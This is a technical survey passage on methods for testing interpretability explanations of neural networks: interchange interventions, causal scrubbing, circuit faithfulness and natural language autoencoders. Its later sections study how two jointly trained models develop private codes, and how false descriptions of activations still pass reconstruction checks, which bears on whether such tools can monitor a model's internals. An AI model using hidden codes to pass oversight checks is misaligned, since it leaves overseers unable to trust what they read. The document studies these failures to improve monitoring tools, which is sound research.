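Interventions can put a model into states that it never reaches on its own. If the pronoun feature never rises above 2.5 on real text, steering it to 4 shows what its output vector can do, but not what it ordinarily does. Limiting the divergence keeps the output close to normal, but the internal activations may still be abnormal. A swap at least uses a value that the model produced on some input, though the model may never have produced it together with the other activations.

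An effect can also disappear because another component compensates for the ablated one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components, which are normally inactive but become active after an ablation. Suppose that ablating the pronoun feature lowers the logit of "she" by 1 and a later component then raises it by 0.9. The probability of "she" falls only from 0.24 to 0.23, so the feature seems to have almost no effect.

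Makelov and colleagues themselves studied a less obvious problem, which arises when researchers swap a single direction in a model's activations. A swap along a direction v of length 1 changes the activation h to

h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

where h′ is the activation on the other input. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and then the output y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The value travels through h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero.

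Now let x be 1 and swap in activations from an input of 5. Swapping h₃ changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, which is correct. Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes h to (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5, since 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. A researcher who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that this direction carries x. The swap took the information from h₁, which the network normally ignores, and passed it to h₂, which is normally zero.

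Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. After reading that Mary and John went to the store and that "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier research had traced this answer to attention heads that pass on the position of the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues searched one feed-forward layer for the direction whose swap most favored the wrong name. They measured the model's preference for "Mary" as the difference between the two names' logits, and calculated the percentage by which the swap reduced it.

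Swapping the whole layer had an effect of −8%, so it slightly helped the right answer. Swapping the one direction had an effect of 46.7%, but removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output reduced this to 13.5%. Swapping the full direction had also pushed the layer's output outside its normal range. A direction in the residual stream, the list of numbers passed between layers, kept most of its effect, which was 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it.

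Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, disagreed with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the removal test to h₃, which everyone accepts as the real path in the copying network. Part of that direction also has no influence on the output, because a rise in h₃ can cancel a fall in h₂. They calculated that without that part, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

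The 20% comes from leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the swap formula requires, brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection. The same holds for what remains of the misleading direction. With or without rescaling, the removal test fails to expose the misleading direction in the network that was meant to illustrate it.

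Wu and colleagues also point out that the swap in GPT-2's feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the measure of preference, the logit difference, can mislead, because it falls by about 50% when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, even though the answer stays the same. That example is far from typical of this task, where the odds in favor of the right name start at around 33 to 1, so halving the logit difference is a substantial shift. Makelov and colleagues argue that three such components together would change the answer.

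Another experiment used facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower and trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return one particular answer, and they say researchers should test it on facts it was not trained on.

They accept that directions like the one in GPT-2's feed-forward layer will be common, but regard them as facts about how networks represent information, not as illusions. This may reasonably describe what a network could do if someone changed its activations. But a label usually describes what the model does on ordinary input, and in that case "illusion" seems fair, because the swap works through a path that the model wasn't using.

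## Intervening to test an account of a whole mechanism

An explanation of a whole mechanism can be wrong even when the label for each part is accurate, because the parts may not combine their results in the way the explanation describes. To test such an explanation, researchers write it as a small algorithm and match each of the algorithm's variables to a site in the network, such as a group of neurons in one layer. They then make the same change to a variable and to its site, and check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output.

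### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y first, then add z. If the network does the same, some site in it should store x + y.

Suppose researchers think they have found this site. They run the network on (1, 2, 3), the base input, and it outputs 6. They also run it on (4, 5, 6), the source input, and record the activation at the site. Then they run the base input again, replacing the activation at the site with the recorded one. If the site stores x + y, it now holds 9 instead of 3, and the network should add z from the base input and output 9 + 3 = 12.

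An output of 12 fits the hypothesis but doesn't settle it. If the site stored x + z, it would now hold 10, and adding the base's y would also give 12. The source (4, 6, 9) is a better choice, because every combination that the site could store leads to a different output:

| The site stores | Value from the source | Added from the base | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing that the network uses | none | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |
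| x | 4 | 2 + 3 | 9 |
| y | 6 | 1 + 3 | 10 |
| z | 9 | 1 + 2 | 12 |
| x + y | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| x + z | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| y + z | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 19 | nothing | 19 |

This is the interchange intervention from the previous section, except that the expected answer now comes from an algorithm. The score is again interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (1 / |D|) · Σ 1[ N(b, L ← s) = A(b, V ← s) ]

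The sum runs over the pairs of base b and source s in a test set D. N(b, L ← s) is the network's output on b when site L is set to the activation it has on s, and A(b, V ← s) is the algorithm's output on b when variable V is set to the value it has on s. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the general theory of when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network.

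A network can answer every input correctly and still have an IIA below 100%. In an example from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a network is correct on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The four inputs form 16 ordered pairs, and each pair allows one swap for each of the algorithm's two intermediate variables, for a total of 32 swaps. The network and the algorithm disagree on 6 of them, which gives an IIA of 26/32, or 81.25%.

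Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore extends the score to swaps along several directions at once. Such a swap changes the activation h to

h + RRᵀ(h′ − h)

where h′ is the activation on the source input and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. With a single column, this is the one-direction swap that Makelov and colleagues studied. A method called distributed alignment search learns R by adjusting it until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

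Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this search on a real version of the example. They trained GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then tested several hypotheses in each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could find x, y and z stored separately. By layer 11, only the hypothesis that the network stored the total still worked. In the layers between, the hypothesis that it stored x + y fit better than those for the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has not yet reached z when it processes y. But even that hypothesis was only partly accurate, so the two-step algorithm describes the network only on some inputs.

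The hypothesis about the total scored perfectly in every layer, including those where the network had not added anything yet. It predicts only that the output will be the source's total, and swapping 256 directions was enough to carry over everything that determines the answer. A high IIA therefore means little unless the algorithm also specifies the steps in between. Pîslar and colleagues suggest using different algorithms for different inputs and reporting how many inputs the algorithms explain at each level of accuracy.

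### Causal scrubbing

The swaps described so far test one variable at a time. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a whole hypothesis at once. It replaces each activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. It also replaces everything the hypothesis leaves out, since doing so should make no difference.

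One of their examples is a network that reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. Another part, C, and the third number should be irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test works backwards from the output:

1. D should be "true", so the researchers randomly choose another input for which it should also be "true", such as (8, 0, 4).
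2. For (8, 0, 4), A should be "true" and B "false". They take A's activation from an input whose first number is above 3, such as (9, 1, 2), and B's from one whose second number is not, such as (7, 2, 5).
3. A should depend only on the first number, so they keep the 9 and take the other two numbers from a random input. They do the same for B, keeping the 2. C's activation comes from a random input too.

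If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "yes". The researchers repeat this for many inputs and compute

performance recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

where L_model is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_shuffled is its loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned. A score of 100% means that the replacements did no harm on average.

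Redwood Research tested a small transformer that judges whether the parentheses in a sequence are balanced. They identified three attention heads that seemed to pass the important information to the output, and made further claims about how those heads obtained it. Adding one of these claims to the hypothesis gave a score of 88%, another gave 84%, and both together gave 72%. The score fell because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

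They also tested the usual explanation of induction, the ability to predict B after reading "A B … A". In the simple version, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a second head uses the mark to find what followed A last time. This version recovered only 35% of the performance. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers revised the explanation to let the second head compare three consecutive tokens and to include several other routes for information.

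A few months later, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote that he no longer knew how to interpret such percentages. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but a lower score could mean that it missed minor details or was useless. He proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that make the network fail. He later said the negative results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

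### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing can give a perfect score to a hypothesis that is too coarse. If the only claim is that the last layer of the adding network stores the total, researchers can replace its activation on (1, 2, 3) only with one from an input that also adds up to 6, such as (2, 2, 2). The network will pass no matter how it computed the total. The test also cannot distinguish between variables that always have the same value in the data. If z is 0 in every test input, a site that stores x + y and a site that stores x + y + z will behave identically.

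A more serious problem is that two errors can cancel out. Suppose a network has to add x, y and z, where z is always 1 or −1. One part computes x + e and another computes y + z + e, where e is equally likely to be 1 or −1, depending on an irrelevant property of the input. The network outputs x + y + z + 2e, so it is always off by 2, and its squared error is 4.

A researcher now proposes that the first part stores x, the second stores y, and z plays no role. Scrubbing takes the first part's activation from an input with the same x and the second part's from another input with the same y. Because the two disturbances come from different inputs, they cancel half the time, which lowers their average squared error from 4 to 2. The wrong value of z adds an error of 2 half the time, which raises the average squared error by 2 and brings the total back to 4. The hypothesis therefore recovers 100%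 of the performance, although it leaves out z.

Redwood Research knew of this problem and suggested letting an opponent make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. In this example, the opponent would point out that both parts contain e. The replacements would then have to use the same e, which would raise the squared error to 4 + 2 = 6 and reveal the missing z.

### Circuits and what replaces the rest of the network

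Many researchers start with a less detailed claim, that a certain group of components carries out a task. They call such a circuit faithful if it still performs the task after they ablate everything else. The best-known example is the circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses "Mary" over "John" in the sentence about the bottle of milk. Its faithfulness score is

F = 100 × (circuit's logit for "Mary" − its logit for "John") / (the same difference in the full network)

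The researchers who found the circuit reported a score of 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much this score depended on the method of ablation. The original test replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences that contained three different names. The score fell when Miller and colleagues used activations from a single such sentence instead, and also when they ablated components at every token, including positions where the circuit was supposed to be active. It rose when they ablated the connections between components instead of whole components. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with connections ablated only at particular tokens, had a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full network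 did.

The result even depended on whether researchers averaged before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full network scores "Mary" above the alternative by 4 on one prompt and by 0.5 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and by 1. Averaging these margins first, as the original researchers did, gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5), or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages for individual prompts varied so widely that the circuit often failed to match the network, even though the average looked good.

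There isn't always a correct choice of ablation, because different choices test different claims. Setting activations to zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that compute it. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only needs the parts that select between the names. Miller and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a compiled network whose program they knew. One connection carried only token positions, so it belonged to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement came from another input.

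A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which the input is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. With B set to 0, A still produces the right output, so the circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, and so is {B} for the same reason. To check completeness, researchers can remove the same component from the circuit and from the full network and compare their outputs. Without A, the circuit {A} always outputs 0, while the full network still gets the right answer through B.

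*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* also tests whether a circuit is minimal, meaning it contains nothing superfluous. In the example with two copies, this test makes the problem worse, because it rules out {A, B} and gives no reason to choose between {A} and {B}. An interchange intervention works better. When X is 0 and researchers set A to 1, the full network outputs 1. The circuit {B} predicts 0 because it leaves out A, and {A} fails in the same way when they set B to 1. Only {A, B} predicts both results.

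### Where the benchmarks stand

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a shared benchmark with four tasks and five models. In one track, methods rank a network's components and connections by importance. The benchmark measures the faithfulness of the resulting circuits at many sizes and takes the area under the curve, so a method does well if even its small circuits are faithful. In the other, methods look for where a network stores a given variable, and the benchmark tests whether changing the variable there has the expected effect.

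In the benchmark's first results, methods that estimate each component's effect and methods that learn which components to keep did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported in November that, in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods improved circuit finding, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. It also reported that non-linear methods brought substantial gains in finding variables.

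Both tracks test where something happens. Researchers supply the variable in the second track. The first doesn't require a description of what the components do, so an agent could do well in it even if it wrote a false description of every head in a circuit. Haklay and colleagues come closer to testing such descriptions by checking whether heads that supposedly have the same role are interchangeable.

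### Many perfect explanations of one small network

Several different explanations may all get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could search for every such explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute this as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". These are different mechanisms because, when both inputs are 1, the intermediate steps of the first ("a or b" and "a and b") are both true, while those of the second ("a without b" and "b without a") are both false.

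The researchers first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answers. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In a second search, they started with two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps with an IIA of 1. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

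Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four gates. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

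Some of these numbers are large because the test is lenient. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit needs four right answers to pass. Two circuits also count separately even if they differ by one useless connection. Méloux and colleagues allowed only explanations made of logic gates with values of 0 and 1. But none of this explains the perfect matches for two different algorithms in the same network. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should show why.

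Some evidence from language models is more encouraging. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) used the task with two names to test GPT-2 small and five models of the same design. The five were trained the same way from different random starting points. In each of them, exactly one pair of the 144 attention heads was enough to carry the relevant variable. GPT-2 small needed three heads, although all six models were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate. So the smallest set of heads can be unique within a model, at least for one task and one threshold, but another model with the same behavior may need a different number.

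### When the matching has no limits

The second objection concerns how researchers match an algorithm to a network. Distributed alignment search looks for variables along straight directions, but the definition of a match does not require straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under a few further assumptions, that if the matching can use any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it.

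The adding network shows roughly why. Suppose every input produces a different activation, so all three numbers can be recovered from it. A complicated enough matching function could then recover (1, 2, 3) from the base and (4, 5, 6) from the source, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, 12, and insert any activation that makes the network output 12. The network would get a perfect IIA for storing x + y even if it never computed that sum, because the matching function had done the addition.

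The proof needs five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some activation that produces it. The network must have enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. Finally, the network must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable but note that some can fail. The proof also covers only swaps that use values produced by real inputs, which is how researchers normally do them.

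Their experiments also included networks that could not solve the task. On sentences with two names, they tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear matching function, Pythia models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%. But on a simpler task, even non-linear functions stayed near 50% when the researchers tested an algorithm that copies the first input and does everything else in one step.

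One reply is to allow only linear matching. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of linear functions rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex functions scored almost perfectly from the start. Linear matching therefore seems to give better evidence of what the model has learned. But linear functions sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and a linear search could miss information that networks store non-linearly, as good evidence shows they sometimes do. The recent gains on the benchmark are also hard to interpret, because the non-linear methods may have found variables that linear ones missed, or may have done some of the computing themselves. Running them on networks with random weights would help distinguish between these explanations.

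Another reply is to test on inputs that differ meaningfully from the training inputs. The functions that Sutter and colleagues trained did well on new sentences with familiar names, but the IIA was low when the test sentences contained only names that had not appeared in training. A function that had found where the network stores the order of the names should have worked for any names, so this looks like memorization. This check is easy to run and probably the most useful one here, but it can't help with XOR, which has only four input combinations and so leaves no new ones to test.

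Researchers could also prefer simpler accounts. As the Pythia model trained, simpler matching functions became enough for a perfect score, so it makes sense to report how complex a function was needed. But nobody has a principled rule for trading accuracy against simplicity, and Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuits still left many candidates. For networks with several working routes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead recommends using more kinds of intervention, since each new kind can only rule explanations out. In a large network, though, researchers may not know which interventions would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

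Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network's behavior could use any explanation that works well for that purpose. But explanations that agree on every test so far may make different predictions about new inputs, so a researcher who finds several should report all of them.

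## Reconstruction: recovering an internal state from its description

Unlike interchange interventions, natural language autoencoders don't need a hypothesis about what a site in the network stores. One model describes an activation in English, a second model reconstructs the activation from that text alone, and the score measures how close the reconstruction is to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one.

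### From an activation to text and back

The researchers choose one layer of the subject model, usually about two-thirds of the way through, record the activation at one token and scale it to length 1. The round trip then has three steps:

1. The verbalizer, a copy of the subject model, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation takes the place of one token in this prompt, at the point where the network would normally receive the numbers for a word. The verbalizer writes four or five short fragments of text.
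2. The reconstructor, another copy that keeps only the layers up to the chosen one, reads the text. A learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.
3. The squared distance between the original and the estimate is the error. The reconstructor learns to reduce it directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with smaller errors more likely.

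The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the activation, z is its description, ĥ(z) is the activation rebuilt from that description, and h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

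Plain copies of the subject model did not work, because the verbalizer had never received an activation from a later layer as input and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both copies a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" where each passage stopped, then trained the two copies on these lists and the matching activations. The verbalizer was thus first trained on one model's guesses about another, based only on the text. The warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training on the reconstruction error raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

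A low reconstruction error does not require readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial writing style also helps keep the descriptions legible. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

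### What the descriptions contain

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose. They used five tasks in which they could anticipate what an activation would contain, and a grader had to recover this information from the description. Scores improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but some of the gains were small. On a classification task, Opus 4.6 scored 83% after the warm start and 86% at the end of training. The researchers note that a model with access to the original input would do well on all five tasks. The results therefore don't show that the descriptions reveal anything a reader of the input couldn't find.

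Two models trained together might also encode hidden information in their choice of words. The researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. The descriptions generally agreed with the sparse autoencoder features active at the same token, but tended to be more specific. The quality of the writing in the descriptions got steadily worse over training.

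### Checks from outside the round trip

The best evidence for the method comes from cases in which researchers used a description as a lead and then tested it another way. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The right language appeared in the descriptions well before the model used it, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared.

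In the Russian transcript, the user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions included "Russian" even before that word. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Because the descriptions kept mentioning Russian with so little basis in the prompt, the researchers suspected that the training data contained mismatched prompts and replies, and they later found them. This confirms the hypothesis that the descriptions suggested, but not the wording of any one description.

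For the couplet about the carrot, the researchers tested the planned rhyme by editing the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then had the reconstructor turn both the old and the new text into activations. They added the difference Δ to the model's real activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and mostly chose "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

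Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering may only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gives an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, without naming odd numbers as the answer to give. Steering with the difference made odd numbers much more common than steering with a random direction did. But the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public interface.

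### How often the details are wrong

The description of the carrot couplet also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, uses this as its example of a confabulation, a specific claim that the input or the activation does not support.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Haiku 4.5 to split descriptions into claims and check each one against the input. For Opus 4.6, the input supported about 64% of claims about themes, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of those that gave a detail. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which is a real chronicle of the right dynasty, but the passage did not mention it. The share of false claims stayed roughly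 the same throughout training.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained new autoencoders for three open models with the same method and had a judge model label each claim as supported by the input, contradicted by it or unsupported. An index that combines false or unsupported claims with writing defects rose with the fraction of variance explained (FVE), with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. In explanations from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted.

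Yet the same descriptions were informative. Using only a description from one of the released autoencoders, a judge picked the true continuation of a passage from ten options at least 96% of the time. One of Lek and colleagues' examples suggests how both results can hold. In the source passage, a singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description includes "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", which are all wrong, but a reader still learns that the passage is giving someone's real name and that the name may end in something like "-ell".

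These rates measure whether the input supports a claim, which isn't quite the same as whether the claim is true of the activation. For example, the verbalizer wrote that the couplet would probably end in "rabbit". The word was not in the input, but the steering experiment suggests that the model represented it internally. A strict judge could count such a claim as unsupported. That may inflate the figures somewhat, but it doesn't account for errors such as the three invented names for one singer.

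### Starting from false descriptions

If reconstruction rewarded true descriptions, training should correct a verbalizer that starts with false ones. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment changed only the warm start, for which Claude wrote descriptions that were related to each passage but false.

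| Warm start | Final FVE | Claims judged true after the warm start | Claims judged true after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstructed activations almost equally well, although the judge found 99.3% of the false version's claims untrue of the text. Training made the false version very slightly more truthful and the normal version much less truthful.

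A reconstructor can recover an activation from false claims because it only needs them to vary with the input in a regular way. Suppose a verbalizer writes "a recipe" whenever the text is about dogs and "dogs" whenever it is a recipe. A reconstructor trained on these descriptions would learn to swap the two, and would be as accurate as one trained on correct descriptions. The actual descriptions were also partly true. Claude usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly even when told to make everything up, and those words may be enough to recover much of the activation.

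The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and even its normal autoencoder was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower FVE, about 0.61, so a higher FVE does not mean more truthful descriptions across different autoencoders either.

### Changing one claim at a time

The FVE is an average over whole descriptions, so a finer test is to alter a single claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this for the autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The test uses a score based on the cosine between the original and rebuilt activations:

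r = (cos(ĥ, h) − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

where c₀ is the average cosine for mismatched pairs, so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1. A model rewrites the description z with one claim c changed to a false alternative, and the drop is

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2%, 2.1% and 1.6% were grounded at thresholds of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, respectively. Results like these depend on careful editing, because another editing model often rewrote more than the one claim, which made the grounded share look about seven times larger.

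The figure of roughly 2% is a lower bound. In a control with a topic that the activation did encode, the method recovered the topic only 28% of the time. Repetition could also hide a claim's importance, because if two fragments mention the same subject, changing one leaves the other in place. Still, the score depends on the overall subject matter and hardly at all on any one detail. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of its score, while masking its content words left only 4%.

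Many of the details may not have been in the activation. Linear probes trained to read specific facts from it reached only about 6% accuracy after correction for chance, compared with 18% for the general topic. When a verbalizer names a person or a place, the name will often be a guess.

Denamganaï adapted the test to compare two descriptions at a time, using the same family of models. The reconstructor converts each description into an activation, and the test records which one is closer to the real activation. The verbalizer's own description was closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Compared with a copy of itself in which one claim had been changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it was closer only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%. These one-claim changes added an average of 0.06 degrees to the reconstructor's error, while light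 paraphrases that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees.

The 60.2% is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's original description was true. By Lek and colleagues' count, about 93% of claims from the released Qwen autoencoder are unsupported or contradicted. Many of the contests may therefore have compared two false claims, and in those there was no reason to expect the original to score higher. The result shows that the score barely responds to a changed detail, but it is weaker evidence about whether the score would favor a true detail over a false one.

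Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, training on the best-scoring descriptions and reinforcement learning. Both used a score computed for each clause, and both raised that score. But in the separate test of individual claims, the grounded share at the middle threshold was 2.5% and 2.0% respectively, both within the margin of error of the original 2.1%. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the clauses being scored without making more of the claims matter.

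### Private codes

A claim can also matter to the reconstruction and still be false. To study this, Dingeto trained small language models on simple stories made from a template, so the correct description was always known. The verbalizer describes the activation at one token in each story. A name, a place and an object appear before that token, and an activity and an ending appear after it. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described her "at the market carrying a mirror", and the description scored 0.94.

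| Detail | Description | Story | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | market | forest | 0.10 |
| Object | mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| Activity | paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| Ending | shell | bead | 0.00 |

Three false details affected the reconstruction, while the only true detail had almost no effect. The activity had the largest effect, even though it came later in the story and the activation could not have contained it. The verbalizer and reconstructor had evidently come to use such words as signals with meanings other than their ordinary ones. Dingeto calls these signals private codes and found them in all five runs with standard training.

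Replacing the reconstructor exposes these codes. Dingeto trained an independent one without any of this verbalizer's output. If "market" is a code that only the original pair shares, the new reconstructor will process it as the ordinary word, and changing it to another wrong place will make little difference. For the kinds of detail that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

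It is less certain whether the large released autoencoders use such codes. Denamganaï had an outside model paraphrase descriptions from the Qwen autoencoder, and the typical paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way toward the reconstruction for another conversation. This rules out a code that depends on exact wording. It is weaker evidence against codes like the one in Mia's story, because "market" could keep its private meaning when someone rewrites it as "marketplace" or translates it into French, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

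Swapping reconstructors tests more directly whether descriptions rely on conventions that only the original verbalizer and reconstructor share. Denamganaï cites work by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could use descriptions from another model's verbalizer, but with a loss equivalent to roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Most of the content is therefore ordinary English that another model can use, though some of the loss may come from such shared conventions.

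### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that better training could not fully solve this problem, because a description can succeed at reconstruction by identifying which activation it came from, even if it is wrong about what that activation does.

They imagine a description with two parts. The first lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second gives its supposed purpose, to make bad news sound gentler. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, removing the second part, or replacing it with a false claim such as "the model is estimating the reader's social class", would not change the score. In practice, the extra words would probably move the reconstruction a little. But the verbalizer's score would then rise if they moved it closer to the original, whether or not the claim was true.

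Their other example comes from an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 named the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's feature for Texas with one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, so they would score equally if the reconstructor recovered only Texas. But only the first phrase explains how the model got from the question to the answer, and it took the intervention to confirm that explanation.

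Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the reconstructor is sensitive to truth. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true ones increased the error more than removing false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that removing false claims related to the text also increased the error more than removing unrelated false ones, as expected if the reconstructor is sensitive to closeness to the subject. True claims would then matter most because they are closest. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment did not test any claim about what the model was doing with it.

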